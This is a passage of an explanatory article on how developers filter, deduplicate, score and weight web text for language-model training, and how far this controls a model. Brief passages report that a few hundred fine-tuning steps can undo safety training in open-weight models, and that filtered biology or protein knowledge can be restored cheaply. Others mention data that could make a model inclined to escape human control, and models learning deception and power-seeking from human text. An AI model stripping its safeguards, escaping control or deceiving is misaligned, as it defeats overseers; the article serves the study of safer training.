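# Filtering and Curating Training Data, and How Much Control over an AI Model It Gives

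## Training data and what it means to control a model through it

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Developers assemble a very large body of text, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. All of the model's knowledge, whether of chemistry, French grammar or how people argue on forums, comes from this text or from later training.

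To assemble training data, developers gather web pages, extract the readable text, delete duplicates, drop some pages altogether, decide how often each source should appear, and increasingly have other models write new text. Curation covers all of these choices, while filtering means only the removal of documents, or parts of documents, by a rule or a classifier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, lists removing dangerous knowledge and reducing copyright and privacy violations among the uses of curation. How far a developer can determine what a model will be by choosing its training data depends on controllability, which is how precisely the developer's choices determine what the trained model can do and how it behaves.

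### Predicting the next token

A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, and the five larger ones share a vocabulary of 250,624 distinct tokens.

Take the sentence "The virus enters the cell through a receptor". After reading "The virus enters the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure looks up the token that really came next, "cell", and computes a penalty, the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Over a text of n tokens the procedure takes the average:

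loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and moves on to more text. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion parameters. Its first training stage consisted of about 450,000 adjustments, each based on some 34 million tokens.

The loss formula does not distinguish true statements from false ones, or harmless text from harmful text. A model lowers its loss on a virology paper by getting better at virology, and on an abusive forum thread by getting better at writing abuse. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on which documents are in its training data.

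### The three training stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The K2 Team trained its flagship on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material. The team's pretraining data include roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which a model wrote or rewrote. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller run at the Allen Institute for AI that used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, with a new collection of academic PDFs. Three reports from 2026 give counts between these two: 7.1 trillion tokens in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 6.4 trillion for the first of several stages in the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, and 12.5 trillion in *Motif 3*.

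These figures are only roughly comparable, since tokenizers differ in how much text they fit into a token. The Motif developers calculate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers they tested. Some developers also drew on datasets that others had already cleaned and selected, rather than starting from a raw copy of the web. The Instella-MoE developers used public datasets of this kind, and about 70% of Motif 3's pretraining text comes from one family of them, Nemotron. Much of the curation behind a model may therefore have been done by people other than its developers.

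Midtraining, also called annealing, continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully selected body of text at or after the end of pretraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web search, defines it as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Its developers built a schedule of about 600 billion tokens from a pool of 2.86 trillion candidates, and kept between 9% and 13% of the mix as ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's breadth. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens and shifted the mix toward long documents, reasoning, code and records of models using tools to carry out tasks. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 to 100 billion of long documents, and included instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training.

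Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. Developers have three main methods, and Olmo 3's reasoning model went through all of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, a checking procedure scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning gives the developer less direct control over the data, because the model generates the text it learns from while the developer supplies the tasks and the scoring.

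Training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's developers used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining (including long documents) and 45 billion in post-training. Post-training, the stage that makes Olmo 3 an assistant, supplied less than 1% of its tokens. Example answers made up 330 billion of the K2-Horizon flagship's training tokens, or about 2% of the total excluding reinforcement learning.

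Pretraining and midtraining also took most of the time, about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed to train and evaluate their larger reasoning model on a cluster of 1,024 processors. A developer who later discovers a mistake in the pretraining data must accept it, try to correct it in a later stage, or repeat most of that training. The K2 Team therefore used small experiments to settle its main pretraining decisions beforehand, including the mix of sources.

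### Classifiers and their thresholds

A pretraining set holds at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so developers sort them with software. The crudest tool is a list of forbidden words. A finer tool is a text classifier, a usually small model trained on labelled examples to score how likely each document is to belong to some category, typically on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

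*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) combined the two. The researchers wanted to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The subject a filter is meant to remove is called its target knowledge, or the forget set. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents with two or more of those terms. Just under 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two and needed no further check. The rest went to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents, some from the target subject, some from general biology and some from elsewhere. Even in the two-step version, the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

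Precision and recall measure how well a filter of this kind works. Precision is the share of flagged text that belongs to the target, and recall is the share of the target text that the filter flags. Lowering the classifier's threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Suppose a collection of one million documents contains 10,000 about dangerous virology. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 6,000 documents, of which 5,700 are about dangerous virology. Precision is 95%, but recall is only 57%, and 4,300 target documents stay in the training set. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 19,000 documents, including 9,500 of the target documents. Recall rises to 95%, but precision falls to 50%, and the filter removes 9,500 harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

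Even a good classifier can cause that loss. The one in this example wrongly flags fewer than 1% of the harmless documents, but dangerous documents are so rare that there are as many false alarms as correct flags. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the developer worries more about missing a dangerous paper or about training a model that knows too little ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter. Their strong filter used the word list alone and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. Adding the classifier at midtraining cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had caught, which reduced the removed share to 4.96%.

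Recall is also harder to measure than precision. A developer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the documents the filter removed, but estimating recall requires knowing how many documents it missed, and those are scattered among hundreds of millions of others. In practice, developers test the filter on a labelled sample and hope that the sample resembles the whole dataset.

### Open weights

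Parameters are also called weights, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further. Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon also publish their training data, but the K2 Team notes that developers of open-weight models rarely do.

Curating training data matters more when a model's weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor what users ask and block certain answers. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without these controls, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards added in post-training remain in the downloaded model, but O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo them. A model that never acquired dangerous knowledge would not depend on such safeguards in the same way, which is why these researchers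 looked to pretraining data.

### Dataset, capabilities, dispositions

"Control through data" can mean control over the dataset, the capabilities a model learns from it, or the model's dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave. People often switch between these meanings without noticing. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from the training data.

The dataset no longer contains the papers that the filter caught. This is a fact about the files, and an outsider with access to them could check it by searching them.

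Only tests of the model can settle whether it lacks the knowledge, because news reports, textbook chapters and papers in neighbouring fields may still contain enough to reconstruct part of the subject. The evidence so far is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did poorly on questions about the target subject but could still use the missing information when a user placed it in the prompt. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports signs that Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, had learned something about the virulence of viruses despite the filtering of its data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), models that had seen no viral proteins in training did much worse on viral tasks, but further training costing under 80 dollars restored the lost performance.

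Even if the removal worked and the model knew almost no virology, it might either refuse a request for help with a dangerous virus or comply and produce confident nonsense. A model with full knowledge of the subject might refuse every such request. The deleted papers contained facts and methods, but a developer can't remove willingness to help a stranger with a weapon in the same way, because it isn't a topic that can be found in a dataset and deleted.

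*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that choosing data shapes a model's dispositions only indirectly, because the data influence the course of training, training produces some internal structure, and that structure determines behaviour. Two models can fit the same training data equally well while computing their answers in different ways, and may then behave differently in situations the data did not cover. This is called underspecification. The paper compares AI developers to chemical engineers, who control the ingredients and conditions of a reaction. Developers can predict the loss that a given dataset and training setup will yield, but unlike the engineers, they do not know the exact properties of the result in advance.

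Pretraining may also leave habits that later training fails to remove. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks, in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* by Byrnes (2023), agreed that developers control a model's training better than anyone controls a human's. But he suspected that models keep drives from pretraining, such as a pull toward continuations that look like plausible web text, and he considered removing them part of the remaining work.

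### Two claims about control

In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, Quintin Pope (2023) states the optimistic view plainly: "We can control all of the AI's data". Parents and schools, he says, control only a small part of what a child experiences. In the discussion below the essay, he attributes both what a system can do and what it is inclined to do mainly to its training data. He advises leaving out data that would make a system able and inclined to escape human control.

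A counterargument is that relying on internet text takes away much of that control, because the developer is selecting from what other people happened to write. *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data* (2024), an essay with much of Pope's optimism, describes human training text as having "almost totally unknown content". Its optimism about control depends on text that developers have models write for training.

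## How web text is cleaned, filtered and mixed into a training set

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and run it through a series of mostly automatic steps. They usually extract the text first, then identify its language, filter it with simple rules, remove duplicates and benchmark answers, score its quality and, last, decide how heavily to weight what remains.

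Developers differ in how many of these steps they carry out themselves. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model for which the company processed every source in-house. Marin, an open project that builds language models, starts from 152 datasets that others have prepared. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains Marin's pipeline, Datakit.

### Extracting the text

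A crawled page arrives as HTML that mixes the article with menus, adverts, hidden elements and formatting instructions. A program called an extractor separates out the article. Creators of the largest public datasets either use the plain text that Common Crawl supplies or run one rule-based extractor on every page. Three extractors are common. jusText splits a page into blocks and classifies each by its length, link density and share of very common words. Trafilatura also tries to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse applies simpler rules and runs faster.

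Li, Gardner and colleagues at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington tested the effects of that choice in *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026). They ran all three extractors on the same crawled pages, then applied the same filters, taken from the public dataset DCLM-Baseline, to each extractor's output. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one. The filters score the extracted text rather than the original page, so a page can pass with one extractor and fail with another. On about 27% of the larger domains, one extractor accounted for at least 60% of the surviving pages.

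Keeping every page that passes the filters with any of the three extractors yields more text than using one extractor. On the largest pool, Resiliparse alone gave 386 billion tokens, and all three together gave 565 billion, or 46% more. The study's headline figure of 71% also depends on loosening the quality threshold for the other two extractors from the top 11% of their pages to the top 15%. After a second round of deduplication, the gain is at most 58%.

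The extra text had little effect on the average score across standard tests. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 47.4 on a suite of language tasks with Resiliparse alone and 47.6 with the larger union. But its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, fell from 52.9% to 50.8%. When the researchers got a similar amount of text by loosening the threshold for Resiliparse alone, MMLU accuracy fell further, to 47.4%. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be noise.

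The effect was larger on tables and code. Li and colleagues trained models on a mix in which 20% of the text came from pages with data tables, then tested them on questions about tables. The models answered 11.9% correctly when Resiliparse had extracted the text, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which generally deletes tables. jusText also drops many blocks of code. Adding programming pages late in training raised a model's average coding score from 22.5 to 25.0 when Resiliparse had extracted them, but lowered it to 21.4 when jusText had. A developer can therefore weaken a capability unintentionally by choosing a standard extraction tool.

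Microsoft used different extraction methods for different sources. Its engineers wrote extractors by hand for some sites and used a language model for others, which could keep or delete passages of the original but not add any. They left Wikipedia in its raw markup, though it was about three times as long as the converted text, because conversion often damaged the summary boxes beside articles and training on the full markup gave better results. *Dripper* (2025) uses a small language model as a general extractor and reports a 1.08% gain over a Trafilatura baseline in models trained on its output.

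### Language and simple rules

The next program estimates which language each page is in. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, includes only pages with an English score of at least 0.65. Besides removing pages in other languages, this threshold can also exclude pages that mix two languages and English that differs from the examples used to train the language classifier.

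Developers then filter the text. *Data, Data, and Data*, a university lecture by Held, sorts the filters into rules, perplexity filters and classifiers. A rule is an explicit condition that a programmer writes. FineWeb's creators blocked a list of web addresses, then checked the language, then applied rules about the text. Microsoft's rules catch, among other things, automatically generated code and errors left by software that reads scanned pages. A rule may suit some sources but not others. In one late stage of training, Microsoft kept web-design files from its best code repositories, where they usually belong to larger projects, but removed them from weaker ones, where they are mostly poor standalone pages.

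For a perplexity filter, developers train a small language model on text they consider good and measure how well it predicts each new page. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step, and a loss of 6 gives about 400. A filter that deletes everything above some perplexity removes garbled text, but it also removes poems, text in unfamiliar dialects and pages on subjects missing from the reference text, because these have high perplexity too.

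### Removing duplicates and benchmark answers

The web contains a lot of repeated text, and a model that trains on many copies of a page tends to memorise it. Microsoft looked for five kinds of repetition: menus and footers that recur across pages, exact copies, near-copies, pages built from one template, and documents written independently but with nearly the same content. The last kind is common in code, where thousands of students solve the same exercise in much the same way.

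To find near-copies, the pipeline treats each page as a set of short word sequences and computes the share that two pages have in common:

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two pages contain 1,000 distinct sequences between them and share 800, their similarity is 0.8, which was Microsoft's threshold. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so developers use a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the pipeline stores only the smallest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same smallest number equals their similarity. The pipeline repeats this with many hash functions, groups the resulting numbers, and compares only pages that match on every number in at least one group. With 20 groups of 10 numbers, for example, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has about a 90% chance of being compared,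 while a pair with a similarity of 0.5 has about a 2% chance.

Near-copies can differ in ways that matter. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company prepared data for an image generator, gives the example of many copies of a clock drawing, each showing a different hour. Deleting all but one prevents the model from memorising the clock, but might also remove images that could teach it to tell the time. Deduplication removed almost a quarter of OpenAI's images, and the company worried that this had hurt the model, but human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set. OpenAI then tested that model with 50,000 captions from the training data and found no copied training images, whereas an earlier model had copied a few hundred.

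Developers also have to decide which copy of a duplicated document to keep. Microsoft ranks its datasets and keeps each duplicated document only in the highest-ranked dataset that contains it. As a result, changing one dataset can move text out of another even when nobody has added anything new. This makes it harder to work out how much a single dataset contributes.

Developers need to search training data separately for benchmark questions and answers. If a model has trained on them, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and the developer can't use it to tell what its other choices achieved. Datakit deletes any document that shares an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark, but exact matching misses reworded or translated questions. Datasets that others have already cleaned can also contain benchmark questions. In a retrospective on an earlier model, Marin reports finding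 questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, in a ready-made bundle of training text.

### What counts as quality

Most of the remaining pages are readable, unique and in the right language, but many are of little use for training. Developers sort them with quality classifiers, which work like the biology classifier described earlier but identify "good" text instead. No one can define good text precisely enough to write a rule for it, so developers give the classifier examples. The choice of examples greatly affects which pages are kept, as two public datasets show.

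*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that the classifier for DCLM-Baseline was trained on 200,000 positive and 200,000 negative examples. The negative examples were random web pages. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models. The other half were questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-voted answer. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that the classifier's standard of quality is therefore mostly question-and-answer text, rather than the prose of books or encyclopedias.

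The classifier itself, fastText, is simple enough to run on the whole web. It learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages the vectors over a page, and turns the average v into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·v + b))

Training adjusts the vectors and the values a and b until positive examples score high and negative ones low. The developers then kept roughly the top tenth of pages. Since the classifier averages over words, it can only detect vocabulary typical of the positive examples, not whether an argument is sound or a claim is correct. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise the score most, including "Why", "Answer:", "assistant." and "ELI5", the forum's abbreviated name.

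*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) looked at pages that a classifier trained in the same way had rejected with near certainty. Many were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as low quality. Its negative examples were random web pages, which include good journalism.

FineWeb-Edu was instead filtered using a language model's ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. FineWeb-Edu's creators then trained a classifier that takes much less compute to run to reproduce those scores, and applied it to FineWeb. A threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. Lowering the threshold by one point would have kept 5.4 trillion, or 36%, which is about 4 trillion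 more tokens.

Those scores come from a prompt to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page gets its third point if it introduces ideas relevant to school curricula and its fifth if it is perfectly suited to the classroom. Even an excellent research paper written by a specialist does not fit that description.

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better than models trained on other open web datasets on MMLU and on two tests of science questions. On MMLU, they matched the final result of one rival dataset with almost ten times fewer tokens. These tests resemble school and university exams, so they favour a filter that selects teaching material. They don't measure what the discarded 91% would have contributed to other abilities, such as understanding slang or following an argument between neighbours.

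Newer pipelines combine several definitions of quality. The GneissWeb developers used DCLM's classifier together with one of their own, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Microsoft kept AI-written text out of pretraining as far as it could, but its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) lists AI-generated data among the means of classifying pages by quality and topic. A developer that wants to train only on human writing may still use another model to select that writing.

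### Whose writing passes

A classifier trained to detect a quality can respond to the style that usually accompanies it. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) tested this by rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia and scoring both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The rewritten pages scored higher in all 26 subject areas. Human annotators then used FineWeb-Edu's prompt to rate the pages whose scores had changed most. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's, which suggests that part of the error was already in the classifier's training labels. These pages were extreme cases, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

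Two older studies examined whose writing text filters remove. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined C4, a dataset whose creators had deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. This filter removed text in African American English far more often than text in white-aligned English, and it removed many inoffensive pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan et al., 2022) rebuilt the kind of filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favoured pages resembling books, Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit. When applied to articles from American school newspapers, the filter gave higher scores to those from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

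Few developers still use those exact filters, but newer ones work the same way, since every classifier measures resemblance to chosen examples. The method is also spreading to more languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses FineWeb-Edu's prompt, adding only which language the page is in, so it applies the same idea of what belongs in a classroom to every language.

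OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 is one of the few publicly documented cases of a developer noticing, measuring and correcting such a skew. To remove violent and sexual images from the training data, OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all of them, and they removed about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. To check the effect of the filtering, the company trained one version of an earlier image generator on the full data and another on the filtered data. When prompted with "a ceo", the model trained on the full data produced more images of men than women, while the one trained on the filtered data produced almost only images of men.

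OpenAI suspected two causes, either of which would make the filter remove more pictures of women. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. A quick check of the captions showed that the word "woman" appeared 14% less often after filtering, while "man" appeared only 6% less often.

The correction did not bring back any images. It gave the survivors different weights. OpenAI's own illustration begins with equal numbers of cat and dog photos. A filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. To do this without naming every affected group, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and used its answer to set the weight:

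weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered set is of a type that the filter made less common, so it receives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original values.

The method only restores the balance of the unfiltered data, and a model trained on that data already drew mostly male executives. It also can't restore a group that the filter has removed completely, because no examples are left to weight. And OpenAI checked only a handful of hand-picked keywords, so it would have missed a skew in anything it hadn't thought to count. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for the next version of the generator, again lists sexualised images of women and biases learned by the filter as concerns.

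### Datakit, from 25 trillion tokens to 200 buckets

Weights can also replace much of the filtering. A filter gives every page a weight of one or zero, whereas Datakit sorts pages into groups and sets how often training should draw from each. Held says weaker text may be worth including because "much of what the model encounters in the world will be messy".

For Marin's most recent large training run, Datakit began with 18.71 billion documents containing 25.25 trillion tokens. A few datasets, drawn largely from public web crawls, supply most of that data. They come from the Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European Union language project. The rest comes from many smaller datasets of books, research papers, mathematics problems and illustrations stored as code.

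Deduplication across all 152 datasets removed 2.33 billion documents, about 12% of the total. They held 2.13 trillion tokens, or 8% of all tokens. The search for benchmark answers removed another 13.66 billion tokens, about 0.05%. Roughly 23.1 trillion tokens remained.

Datakit then labels each document by topic and quality. One model converts the document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The pipeline uses the embedding to assign the document to one of 40 topics, which nobody defines in advance. A second model, trained on labelled examples, places the document in one of five quality bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. Combining the topics and bands gives 200 buckets, which hold an average of about 115 billion tokens each.

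A mixture is a list of 200 weights that add up to one. A bucket with a weight of 0.02 supplies 2% of the training tokens. To choose the weights, Marin's developers ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different weights, measured each model's benchmark performance, and fitted a regression to the results. Choosing the weights by hand would have been guesswork, and testing each idea on a full-size model would have been too expensive.

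### How the regression works

*RegMix* (2024) describes the basic method. Developers generate random mixtures and train a small model, called a proxy, on each. They fit a formula that predicts the result from the weights, use it to evaluate a very large number of mixtures that nobody has trained on, and train the full-size model on the one with the best prediction. In its simplest form, the formula is linear:

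predicted score = β1w1 + β2w2 + … + βkwk

Each w is the weight the developer chose for a bucket. Each β is an unknown number representing how much that bucket helps. The regression finds the values of β that bring the predictions as close as possible to the measured scores, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose there are three buckets, and the proxy runs give β = 50 for textbooks, 40 for code and 30 for forum posts. A mixture of 20% textbooks, 20% code and 60% forum posts has a predicted score of 10 + 8 + 18 = 36. With 50% textbooks, 20% code and 30% forum posts, the prediction rises to 25 + 8 + 9 = 42. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second, while a training run may take hours or days.

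The formula in this example also has a weakness, because it gives the highest score, 50, to a mixture of 100% textbooks. That mixture would be a poor choice, since textbooks would soon run out, training would repeat them many times, and no proxy run had tested anything similar. Developers therefore use curved formulas with diminishing returns, or restrict the search. Microsoft sampled its candidate mixtures around an existing baseline and allowed training to repeat any dataset at most eight times.

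The effect of one bucket also depends on the others in the mix. Code may help more when the mix also contains mathematics, and two similar sources may help little more than one. 200 buckets form 19,900 possible pairs, and about 1,000 runs is only about five per bucket, far too few to estimate a separate effect for every pair. Anyone fitting a regression to that many runs has to assume that most of these interactions are small or follow a simple pattern.

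Developers still report useful gains. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, says its version of the method, Olmix, produced a mixture that was 12% better on later tasks than no mixing and needed a third of the data. Olmix also lets developers reuse parts of an old solution when a dataset changes, since repeating the whole search each time would take a lot of computation. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fits the regression to each proxy's loss throughout training rather than only at the end, so the mixture can change as training proceeds. This method beat RegMix with a quarter of the computation for proxies, though the model used to test it had only 1 billion parameters.

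### What the weights optimise, and whether they carry over

People must choose a goal before regression can be used to find the best mixture for it. Microsoft trained 183 models on 61 mixtures of web text, code and other data, and found that among the best mixtures, a model could improve at predicting code only by getting worse at predicting web pages. The company therefore had to decide how much weight to give each ability. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of the report by the blogger finisky, it gave 50% to coding, 17.5% each to science and mathematics, 10% to general text and 5% to other languages. These are weights in the evaluation, not shares of the data, but the final mixture resembles them. The table shows the mixture for the main pretraining phase, as reported by Microsoft AI.

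| Source | Share of mixture | Distinct tokens available (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Other web text | 14.9% | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 4.7% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
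| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

General web text and multilingual text were the two largest sources available, but together they made up less than 17% of the data used in training. The mathematics data was repeated more than five times on average, while only about one in sixteen of the available multilingual tokens was used. The mixing weights influenced these proportions more than any filter did.

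They also measurably affected capabilities. Microsoft's small models trained on more PDFs and more science and mathematics from the web were better at predicting graduate-level physics. More general web text made little difference, and more code did not help. A developer can therefore strengthen a model in a particular subject fairly directly. But Microsoft's search optimizes for accurate prediction and Datakit's for benchmark scores, so neither accounts for how the finished model will tend to behave.

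Researchers have not settled how many times scarce text can usefully be repeated in training. Microsoft's limit of eight passes is lower than the figure in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, which finds that a small specialised collection can usefully be repeated 15 to 20 times when it is mixed with plenty of other text. The best number depends on the size of the collection, the size of the model and the amount of computation.

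A more serious difficulty is that the mixture that performs best in small experiments may do worse than another in the full-size run. Microsoft researchers found this with an earlier generation of models when they compared a mixture rich in science with one that was about half code, changing only the proportions of the data. Among smaller models, those trained on the science mixture did better on a test of scientific text. The researchers then trained models with 23 billion active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) on about 20 trillion tokens of each mixture. The science mixture led at first, but the code mixture overtook it about halfway through training and stayed ahead until the end.

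The researchers traced the likely cause to two sources of good scientific text with many near-copies and little variety. These made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture. The small models could still learn from them, but the large one had probably exhausted them. Microsoft now tests candidate mixtures at several sizes, and for MAI-Thinking-1 it retrained the finalists with about 2.8 times the computation of the main search. This time the best candidate stayed the best. The final pretraining run was still far larger than that check, so the choice of mixture remained a forecast. The same is true of any pipeline that sets its mixture weights from small runs, including Datakit.

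## Why dependence on internet text limits the developer's choice

Extraction, filtering and weighting only work on text that somebody has already written. A developer can use them to discard a page or repeat it five times in training, but not to create a new one. This limit is the basis of an argument that developers have less control than their freedom to choose data suggests. Capable language models need trillions of tokens, and the internet is the only place where people have written that much. The developer of such a model must therefore select from existing text and cannot specify what the training data will contain.

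In *Selective Temporal Training*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2025) describes small language models that Hayk Grigorian trains entirely on Victorian text. Grigorian trains them from scratch because a pretrained model would keep its modern knowledge. Sloan writes that experiments of this kind were common until about 2020, when developers began racing to collect more text, "basically regardless of provenance". He credits that race with the general abilities of today's models, and on his account developers gave up choosing their text carefully in order to get them.

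*A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, an essay about making human-level and superhuman AI safe, raises the same concern about behaviour. Web pages, books and videos contain vast numbers of examples of how people act, and a model that learns to imitate them learns deception, prejudice and power-seeking along with everything else. According to the essay, later training probably cannot fully remove what the model learned in pretraining.

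### Why the text has to come from the web

The training runs described earlier used between about 6 and 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, and the last column of Microsoft's mixture table adds up to 30 trillion. A common rule of thumb explains much of this demand for text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, notes that a developer with a fixed amount of computation gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore need 2 trillion tokens. Developers often go well beyond that ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter.

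Paying people to write that much is hardly practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Existing libraries are also too small. Microsoft had about 0.6 trillion distinct tokens of books and journals, enough for 2% of its training run if it used each token once.

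Private writing is plentiful. The same researchers estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. But training on private messages would seriously violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. The text is also split among rival companies. So the claim that only the internet has enough text applies only to text that a developer can realistically obtain. Even OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* says that developers built almost all recent large models on vast amounts of public web data.

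### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the supply of web text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page has some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token covers about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Once they allow for the uncertainty in each figure, their median estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For Common Crawl they estimate 130 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 260 trillion.

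Drawing on two studies of filtering, the researchers judge that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without making models significantly worse. They also account for the gain from training on the same text several times. After both adjustments, they estimate the effective supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Their estimate had been much lower in 2022, when they estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use all of it by 2024. They assumed then that good training text was an even mix of web pages and curated collections such as books and papers. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web text could work better for training than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from training on the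 same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. The amount of usable text depends partly on how well developers can filter and reuse it.

The 2024 study found that training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, developers would use up the supply between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, and sooner if they kept training relatively small models on very large amounts of text. The training sets whose sizes developers have published have grown more slowly. At 2.4-fold a year, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have become about 86 trillion in 2026, almost three times Microsoft's figure. This comparison leaves out companies that do not publish their token counts, including some that build the largest models.

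A developer that runs out of text can still make progress for a while by enlarging the model and keeping the dataset the same size. In Villalobos and colleagues' simple model of this strategy, the gains match those from up to 100 times more computation before they level off.

### What rereading is worth
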